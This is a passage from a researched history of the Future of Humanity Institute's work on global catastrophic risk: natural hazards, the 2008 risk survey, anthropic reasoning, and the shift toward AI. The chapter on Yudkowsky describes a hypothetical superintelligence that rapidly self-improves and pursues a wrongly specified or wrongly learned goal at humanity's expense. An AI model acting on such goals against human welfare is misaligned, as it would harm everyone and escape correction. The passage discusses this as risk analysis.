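Bostrom and Cirkovic would count an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, even if it spared part of the world, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars. They saw no need yet for an exact cut-off between the two, but Baum read the larger figures as a rough threshold. By that standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and the editors' examples include the Black Death, the two world wars and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China.

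The editors also asked whether such a varied collection made more sense than a book on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They thought it did, partly because the dangers share some effects. A large asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. People also make similar mistakes in thinking about these events. The most practical reason was that money and attention are limited. If every expert studies a single hazard, nobody can say which one should get the next million dollars, or notice that a precaution against one danger makes another worse.

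Bostrom and Cirkovic hoped the book would encourage research on existential risk, but they chose the wider subject of global catastrophic risk as a better foundation. This probably also made the book easier to write, because a volcanologist or an insurer could contribute a chapter without a view on the value of lives in the far future.

This loose definition covers many problems. Infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year and heart disease about 18 million, so both were arguably global catastrophes already in progress. The editors conceded this and wrote that it would be perverse if possible disasters drew attention away from actual ones. They added that ageing caused perhaps two-thirds of the 57 million deaths each year, and would top the list of risks if it were merely probable. Yet the book has no chapter on ageing or heart disease. In practice, the editors selected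 disasters that had not happened yet or could suddenly become much worse, and left familiar causes of death to medicine.

### Thirteen risks in three groups

The 2008 book groups its thirteen risks by cause, whereas Bostrom's 2002 classification grouped existential risks by their outcome for humanity, as bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

Three chapters covered natural risks. The geologist Michael Rampino described the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago, which may have cooled the land by 5 to 15°C. Some estimates put the human population afterwards at about 4,000, and the editors thought this was perhaps the closest the species had come to extinction. Archaeologists have since found that people in South Africa did well through the same period, which weakens the case that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity. The astronomer William Napier estimated that an asteroid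 one or two kilometres across could disrupt civilisation and that a ten-kilometre one would have a good chance of killing everyone. NASA was spending about four million dollars a year looking for large asteroids. The third chapter, on radiation from exploding stars and other sources in space, concluded that the danger was very small.

The second group, risks from unintended consequences, is the most mixed:

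- Climate change. David Frame and Myles Allen concentrated on unlikely but extreme warming. Baum took them to be arguing that climate change would probably not become a global catastrophe soon, though nobody could rule it out.
- Pandemics. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist, argued that travel and the growing similarity of people's diets and habits help a single germ to spread everywhere.
- Artificial intelligence, in a chapter by Yudkowsky.
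- Physics experiments. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, examined the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole or destroy the planet in some other way, and found it extremely unlikely.
- Social collapse. Robin Hanson, the economist who had started *Overcoming Bias*, argued that a moderate disaster could grow into a huge one if people stopped trusting banks, courts and each other.

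The third group is risks from hostile acts. Joseph Cirincione, an expert on nuclear policy, wrote that the world still had about 26,000 nuclear weapons, down from 65,000 in 1986. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to fire back. William Potter and Gary Ackerman found no credible evidence that terrorists had come close to building a nuclear bomb. The main obstacle was getting the uranium or plutonium.

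Biological weapons don't require such rare material. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba described Australian researchers who were trying to make mice sterile and accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Other scientists had built the polio virus from chemicals that anyone could order. In the chapter on nanotechnology, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder feared that atom-by-atom manufacturing, which did not yet exist, could make weapons cheap enough for small groups to kill everyone who lacked protection.

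The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about totalitarian government. He thought such regimes had eventually weakened because dictators die and their successors may be reformers, and because people could see better lives abroad. Medicine that kept a dictator alive for centuries would remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second.

### What sorting by cause hides

Grouping dangers by cause made the book possible, because it matches the way universities divide up knowledge. Some researchers already counted craters and others tracked stocks of uranium, and each could write a chapter. The grouping also makes it easy to compare how likely the dangers are. Large eruptions and impacts are tens of thousands of years apart on average, while most of the other chapters describe dangers that could arise within a lifetime. The editors concluded that the most likely catastrophes all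 come from human activity. The reading list on the conference website, *Literature on GCR*, has similar headings, such as "Asteroids", "Bio Risks" and "Climate Change".

The editors called the three groups a matter of convenience and gave examples that don't fit neatly into one group. An earthquake is natural, but the number of deaths depends on where and how well people build. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread the germs, although most of the germs come from nature. AI could equally well have gone under hostile acts, since somebody might use it as a weapon.

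A more serious problem is that one precaution may protect against dangers from different groups. Rampino pointed out that the world's grain stores would last about two months, while a huge eruption might ruin harvests for several years. A larger reserve would help just as much after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. A government that considers only huge eruptions, which happen perhaps once in 50,000 years, may think the reserve a waste of money. It could easily decide the reserve is worth buying if it also considers the chance of nuclear war, which the book covers some two hundred pages later.

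Sorting by cause also makes it easy to overlook disasters that set off or worsen one another. Hanson compared social collapse to falling downstairs, where the first slip does little harm but may lead to a second and a third. Caplan noted that people under a dictatorship are afraid to report bad news, so their rulers may miss a different kind of danger. Separate estimates for each hazard leave out both effects. Researchers later did much more work on interacting risks.

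British officials faced the same difficulty. The day after the conference, many of the speakers joined civil servants for a workshop on what governments should do. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that hardly anyone was studying combinations such as a financial crisis and major flooding. The participants recommended that governments plan for several catastrophes happening at once, and for a breakdown of civil order or of relations between countries.

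The officials also worked on a shorter timescale than the academics. John Tesh of the Cabinet Office described a forthcoming National Risk Register, which would rank the emergencies most likely to hit Britain in the next five years. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not appear for fifteen years or more, when it would be too late to start preparing. Tesh replied that his office could look further ahead, but that five years was enough to anticipate most of the common risks. Both were right, since planning for floods and planning for engineered viruses require different timescales. The workshop's first recommendation was that the government fund research on the worst disasters that could happen in 10 to 50 years.

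Some subjects were missing from the book altogether. Baum thought biodiversity loss was the most obvious gap, and the editors regretted having no chapter on large conventional wars.

### Yudkowsky on bias

Yudkowsky, who had no university post, wrote two of the book's chapters and gave two of the conference's lectures. An early draft of the first of those chapters, Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, begins with the observation that "not many people would prefer to destroy the world". Even greedy companies and reckless scientists need a world in which to enjoy their gains. So if humanity destroys itself, it will probably do so by mistake, which makes it worth knowing what mistakes people tend to make.

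One of them, which psychologists call availability, is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The published chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of people on flood plains who refuse cheap, subsidised insurance. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams can make this worse, because they prevent the small floods that would have kept people careful. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so on this account people will tend to underestimate its likelihood.

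Another bias is scope neglect: people's concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. In one experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky thought that human extinction might even push people into a different way of thinking, in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

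Bias can also make people worry too much. In 1982 psychologists asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because the break alone includes every case in which Poland is invaded first. Adding details makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. Anyone who warns of disaster by describing a vivid sequence of events, including Yudkowsky, may therefore make it seem more likely than it is.

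He recognised the danger of using this research selectively. Someone who has learned a list of biases can find one in any opposing argument, and so become harder to persuade. The research therefore cannot show whether the risk of extinction is high or low, but it gives good reason to distrust quick answers.

### Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence

In his other chapter, Yudkowsky argued that most people misunderstand AI because they imagine it as a kind of person. They expect a clever machine to be kind because it is wise, or to rebel because it resents its makers. He preferred to think of a superintelligence as a very powerful "optimization process", which searches an enormous number of possible actions for the few that achieve its goal. This description applies whatever the goal is, so a machine could be extremely good at getting results and still have no concern for human welfare, unless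 its designers had managed to build that concern in.

Yudkowsky also thought that AI might pass very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a machine that could improve its own design would become better at making further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes on average slightly fewer than one more to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI led on average to 0.9994 further improvements of the same size, the first would produce about 1,700 in total (1 ÷ 0.0006) before the process stopped. At 1.0006, the process would have no such limit. A small change in the machine could therefore make a large difference to what follows. Yudkowsky treated the timing of human-level AI as a separate question, since someone could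 expect it to take a century and still expect the step beyond it to be sudden.

If the step is sudden, the designers may have no chance to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky described two kinds of mistake. In a philosophical failure, the designers give the machine the wrong goal and it achieves it. Many decent people in the late nineteenth century, for example, thought communism would make everyone happy, and they might have programmed a machine to impose it forever. In a technical failure, the designers choose a good goal but the machine learns a different one. They might train a machine to make people happy by showing it pictures of smiling faces, and a superintelligence trained this way could cover the solar system with microscopic smiles. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers had to learn how to make AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals match real human values, before anyone learned how to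 make it superintelligent.

The weakest step is the sudden jump, because improvements may get harder as the easy ones run out, so that each leads to fewer new ones than the last. Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* a few months after the conference, and argued that many competing groups would make progress together, as firms do in an ordinary economy. Up to 2026 AI has advanced gradually at several rival companies, which looks more like what Hanson described. But Yudkowsky's jump would begin only once machines could do most of the research themselves, so this record doesn't refute him. The argument about goals doesn't depend on a jump, though slower progress would give people more time to notice a mistake.

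In 2008 AI was still one topic among many. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the conference lists about a dozen subjects, and AI is not among them. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and collapse as the leading dangers of the near to middle term.

### The survey

During the conference the institute passed round an informal questionnaire. It asked for the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100, and for the overall chance of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

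| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
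| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The participants thought a deadly natural pandemic was much more likely than a deadly AI, but a hundred times less likely to kill everyone. Their median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so they seem to have expected, as Yudkowsky did, that a superintelligence that went badly wrong would leave no survivors. The two technologies they rated most likely to cause extinction did not exist in 2008, so they could not base those estimates on past disasters.

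The 19 percent is a poor guide to the real danger, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a space empty because they thought the chance was zero. If more than half did so for a particular danger, its true median would be zero. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and spending four days hearing about little else should raise people's estimates through availability. The categories overlap too, since a nuclear war is also a war. Climate change and asteroids were not on the list, though some participants added them, along with a totalitarian world government.

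The survey is better evidence of what this group believed in 2008 than of how large the risks were. Later surveys have mostly produced lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median "superforecaster", chosen for an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 1 percent. But AI has often advanced faster than forecast. The same specialists expected it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the superforecasters in about 2035. It reached that standard in 2025 and had far surpassed it by the end of 2026.

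### Whole brain emulation

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists the survey and the record of the policy workshop as the institute's first two technical reports. The third, also from 2008, was the roadmap for whole brain emulation, or copying a mind into a computer. The roadmap grew out of the expert meeting of May 2007.

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the task into three stages. Technicians would first preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every cell and connection through the images and turn them into a model. Finally, a computer would run the model, with a simulated body and surroundings.

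The computing power required depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knew. The authors estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if it is enough to model when each nerve cell fires, and roughly 10²² to model the electrical activity along each cell's branches. They thought human emulation might be possible before the middle of the century if this second level of detail was sufficient.

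Computers have roughly kept up with the roadmap, and an American machine passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring map alone also does not show how strongly each cell affects the next.

The institute studied emulation, which has no chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, because it could change human life completely, for better or worse. It might let people survive the death of their bodies, or produce the power-seeking copied mind that Bostrom had imagined in 2002.

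## 2005–2010: methods for estimating risks that have never happened

Researchers cannot estimate the chance of human extinction from past frequency, the way an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. The number of past human extinctions is zero, and it would be zero in any record that a person could read. Researchers can instead list the known hazards and add up the chance that each would kill everyone, but those chances are very uncertain, and the list may leave out a hazard that nobody has thought of.

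Between 2005 and 2010, members of FHI and their co-authors published three papers on how to reason about events that have never happened. All three discuss the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. This fear was a convenient example because physicists had published very low estimates of the danger and explained how they reached them.

### The age of the Earth

The accelerator in Posner's example was the Brookhaven collider. Before it started up, physicists had considered three ways it might cause a disaster. It might create a black hole or a "strangelet" (a clump of the strange matter Posner mentioned). It might also set off vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of the new state spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

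The main reassurance that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth came from cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth and Moon with more energy than any accelerator can produce. These collisions have been happening for more than four billion years without destroying either one. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had made this argument in 1983.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), an extended version of a note in *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom replied that the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few planets would still last for billions of years by luck, and anyone able to consider the risk would be living on one of them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs because some evidence can be seen only if observers exist. Bostrom had published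 a book on such effects in 2002.

To avoid the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for objects whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter (a strangelet) in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Black holes and strangelets that destroy planets must therefore be rare. This check does not work for vacuum decay, because the light from it would arrive at the same moment as the decay.

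They used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the risk of vacuum decay. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. Vacuum decay would destroy the planets in a region and prevent new ones from forming there. If it were common, few regions would last long enough to produce a late planet, and almost all observers would live on early ones.

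Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region is still intact at time t if disasters come on average every τ years. The result shows when observers should expect their planet to have formed. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1 percent would. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven physicists had suggested that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, so the yearly risk from accelerators came out below one in a trillion.

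The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought Tegmark and Bostrom's argument contained a basic mistake. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), he pointed out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If disasters strike only planets that have already formed, and do so at a constant rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years, so the date of formation is no evidence about the rate. Kent's objection is right for asteroids, black holes and most of the other dangers, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, the one case for which Tegmark and Bostrom really need the argument in the extended version of their paper.

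Kent also objected to the last step. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven physicists had shown only that nature triggers such events ten times as often as an accelerator, which would make the bound a hundred times weaker. He also disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small". With six billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of 0.006 lives a year. If the stake is instead the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom later used to argue for preventing extinction, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year.

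### The anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, applied the same idea to volcanoes and asteroids. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) observed that the asteroid impact 65 million years ago had to be about the right size for humans to evolve, because a larger or smaller one would not have caused the mass extinction that led to them. Earth's history may therefore not be a fair sample of what happens to planets.

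Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the resulting error with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens in some past period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives it. People can exist today in two ways:

- There was no catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P.
- There was a catastrophe and people survived it, which has a probability of PQ.

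The total chance that anyone is around is 1 − P + PQ. Among the histories that contain people today, the share that also contain a catastrophe is therefore:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true probability P by this share gives the factor by which, according to the paper, the past record understates the risk:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Suppose that the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. The factor is (0.5 + 0.05) ÷ 0.1, or 5.5. Out of a thousand such Earths, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that have one. Of the 550 Earths that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past. That is one in eleven, which is 5.5 times lower than the true chance of one in two.

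As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that a historical record gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of histories that nobody could observe. An asteroid 100 kilometres across, for example, cannot have hit the Earth in the last million years, because if one had, nobody would be here now.

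They argued that the bias affects hazards that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, and whose frequency scientists estimate mostly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. The bias is a smaller problem for asteroids, which astronomers can count with telescopes, and for exploding stars, which they can see in other galaxies. The authors considered vacuum decay, with Q equal to zero, the extreme case, and criticised a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the new accelerator near Geneva, for relying on the age of the solar system.

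### The case against the shadow

Many people in effective altruism came to accept the anthropic shadow without question. Toby Crisford argued in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), that it rests on a mistake, and a philosopher later argued the same in a working paper.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines two people studying the Earth's volcanoes. Jack lives on Earth. Jill lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth could have harmed her. Both know how often the volcanoes have erupted and that no eruption has killed everyone. Jill should take this record at face value, as she would the results of many coin tosses. Jack should reach the same conclusion, because the only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on geology.

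The figure of 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question. Someone who already knew that P was 0.5 should expect survivors to find fewer eruptions in their past than P implies. But a geologist has to infer P from the record, and must also count human survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the shortage of eruptions in the record.

A larger set of planets makes the cancelling visible. Suppose that a thousand restless planets each have a 50 percent chance of an eruption, that a thousand quiet ones each have a 10 percent chance, and that people survive one eruption in ten:

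| | No eruption | Eruption, with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Restless planets | 500 | 50 |
| Quiet planets | 900 | 10 |

The deadliness of eruptions does not change the odds a geologist should give that the planet is restless. A geologist who finds an eruption in the record should put the odds at 50 to 10, which is the same ratio as the 500 to 100 that would apply if eruptions never killed anyone. A geologist who finds no eruption should put them at 500 to 900 in either case.

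Crisford reached the same result by imagining a planet where a catastrophe might turn the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky have probably seen fewer catastrophes than average, but once they have counted the catastrophes, they learn nothing more from the colour of the sky. Jonas Moss objected in the comments that existence is different, because nobody can observe their own non-existence. Crisford replied with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving carried no information, the player might as well switch guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in a thousand. Moss later withdrew the objection.

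An anthropic shadow can still arise under special assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption, a common rule also used in the doomsday argument, people reason as if they were a random draw from a group of observers called the reference class. Suppose that many inhabited planets share the same unknown rate of catastrophe, and that people count themselves as a random draw only from those living at the same stage of their planet's history. Some such people will exist whatever the rate is, so being one of them is no evidence that the rate is low. Lukas Finnveden and Philip Trammell discussed this case in comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. Trammell doubted that anyone had ever argued for so narrow a class, and Finnveden did not believe that shadows of any significant size were real. Crisford added that Bostrom himself, in his 2002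 book, had distrusted conclusions that depend on one particular choice of reference class.

Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about the rules of anthropic reasoning. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method in which the choice of reference class does not matter if the class is large enough. On the narrower question of volcanoes, the critics of multiplying a geologist's estimate by 5.5 have the better argument.

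The criticism also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 paper. Thomas argues that the absence of vacuum decay here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang is valid evidence, and that it rules out an average interval shorter than 4.5 billion years. At the same confidence level, Tegmark and Bostrom could rule out only intervals shorter than 2.5 billion years. If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were entitled to rely on the Earth's survival.

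### When the safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different worry about very small numbers. A report says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, point out that this is only the chance if the report's reasoning is correct. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

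P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The term P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only one the report supplies. Suppose that it is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

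The corrected estimate is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny. The same allowance for error would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent.

The chance that a scientific paper contains a serious error is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on retractions, that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 or 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

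"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where a risk estimate can go wrong: the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin relied on an incomplete theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps keep the planet warm. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

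One analysis of the Brookhaven collider had used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. The paper also presented the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed, after the machine had been running for five years, as a real example of such a flaw. If Thomas is right, it was not a flaw, but nearly twenty years passed before someone made that case in detail, so it is still a fair example of how hard it is to know whether such an argument is sound.

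Physicists strengthened the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider by giving several arguments that did not all depend on the same assumption, so each covered some of the cases in which the previous one failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If it kept no charge, cosmic rays would have made black holes that consumed dense stars which astronomers can still see.

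According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, Mangano told the Oxford conference in 2008 that the chance of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply that figure. But for the full probability in Ord's sense to be that low, the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance of disaster given a mistake would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of anything in physics.

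To work out how confident people needed to be in the collider's safety, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given that it was wrong would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would take a substantive argument to justify such a low number, and recommended that people from outside physics help review the risk.

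Their case is weakest on that last number. When an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge is safe, the bridge usually stays up anyway. A gap in an argument that black holes are harmless likewise does little to show that they are dangerous, so 0.15 percent could easily be far too high. They admitted that nobody knows what figure to use. They also considered the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be perfect. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

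The collider has since run for years without harm, which rules out a large yearly risk but not a risk of one in a million. The paper's figures are harder to accept than its practical advice, which was to have independent groups repeat the calculations and to have one team attack a safety assessment while another defended it.

### A limit on natural extinction

Ord returned to the question of survival with two Oxford colleagues in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The survival record covers every natural danger, including undiscovered ones, so they did not need a list of hazards.

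If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years so far, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Using the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed instead lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. The chance of human extinction from natural causes in a given century is therefore probably below about 0.1 percent, and perhaps below 0.01 percent.

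Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked for a selection effect. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, anyone able to do this calculation would find that their species had a long past, however high the risk of extinction. They modelled the delay in several ways and found that the bias was small if science could arise early by chance. Under a high risk of extinction, the species that survived to develop science would then be those that did so quickly, and their histories would be short. The bound failed only if an early start was almost impossible. They doubted this, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the bound needs no correction for this effect.

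Fossils support the result. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, typical mammal species go extinct at rates well within the bound, and mass extinctions are tens of millions of years apart.

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Natural diseases can now spread by aeroplane, and nuclear weapons are new. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that even if only one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause extinction, those odds put the extinction risk that year at more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

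The same calculation gives only a weak bound for nuclear weapons. They have existed for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. The record for engineered viruses and advanced AI is shorter still. Cosmic rays could stand in for particle accelerators because similar collisions had already occurred in nature, but hydrogen bombs and computers have no natural equivalent. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore left such technologies out of their bound.

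Ord's formula still holds for new technologies, but it gives less guidance. With AI, the chance that a safety argument is wrong may be one in two instead of one in a thousand, and the result then depends mostly on a guess about how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. The philosopher Huw Price accepts this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that probabilities for such risks have to come from experts' contested judgements, as they often do in risk management, and that people cannot avoid using them because doing nothing is also a choice.

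## 2009–2024: AI becomes the main subject at Oxford, and the institute closes

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk and planned to give AI one chapter. Sandberg recalls that the chapter soon grew too large, because the risks from a machine much cleverer than people turned out to be a far bigger subject than anyone had expected. The chapter gradually replaced the rest of the book and appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

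Bostrom had written about AI before the institute existed. In 1997 he predicted that computers would become powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024. But until 2009 AI was one of many dangers the institute considered, and much of its paid work was on human enhancement.

### Why enhancement gave way

By 2010 the institute was winding down its research on cognitive enhancement. Positions in the ethical debate were fixed, so another paper on smart drugs would probably not have changed anyone's mind, and AI looked more urgent.

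A paper that Bostrom later wrote with Carl Shulman, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), helps to explain why enhancement looked slow. They considered parents who use IVF and pick the embryo with the best genetic prediction of intelligence. They assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random draws lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add:

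1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

That is a large gain for one child, but few parents would use the method at first, and their children would need more than twenty years to become scientists. A child selected in 2014 would be about eleven today, and in that time AI has passed the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated enhancement as one of several routes to minds greater than any human's. He expected machines to go much further, because a brain has to fit inside a skull and its cells signal far more slowly than electronic circuits.

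The choice to focus on AI was less obvious in 2010 than it looks now, because most experts did not think AI was advancing quickly. Neural networks became the leading method only after their success in image recognition in 2012.

### Conferences, hires and forecasts

In January 2011 the institute held its first meeting explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and gave participants an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was one of the speakers. The institute held the second conference in December 2012, alongside a technical meeting on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the things people can. This meant that researchers trying to build such AI could stay in Oxford to discuss what it might do.

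The institute also hired its first specialists in technical AI safety, which is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Stuart Armstrong started in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. They joined a study group that discussed drafts of the book and wrote papers of its own. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, also arrived in 2011.

Members of the institute often asked specialists for forecasts. At the 2011 conference, the median participant estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. In a much larger survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. When Grace repeated the survey in 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% at 2047, more than a decade earlier than before. Sandberg concludes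 that experts agree on very little and that there is good reason to distrust both their individual forecasts and the average.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

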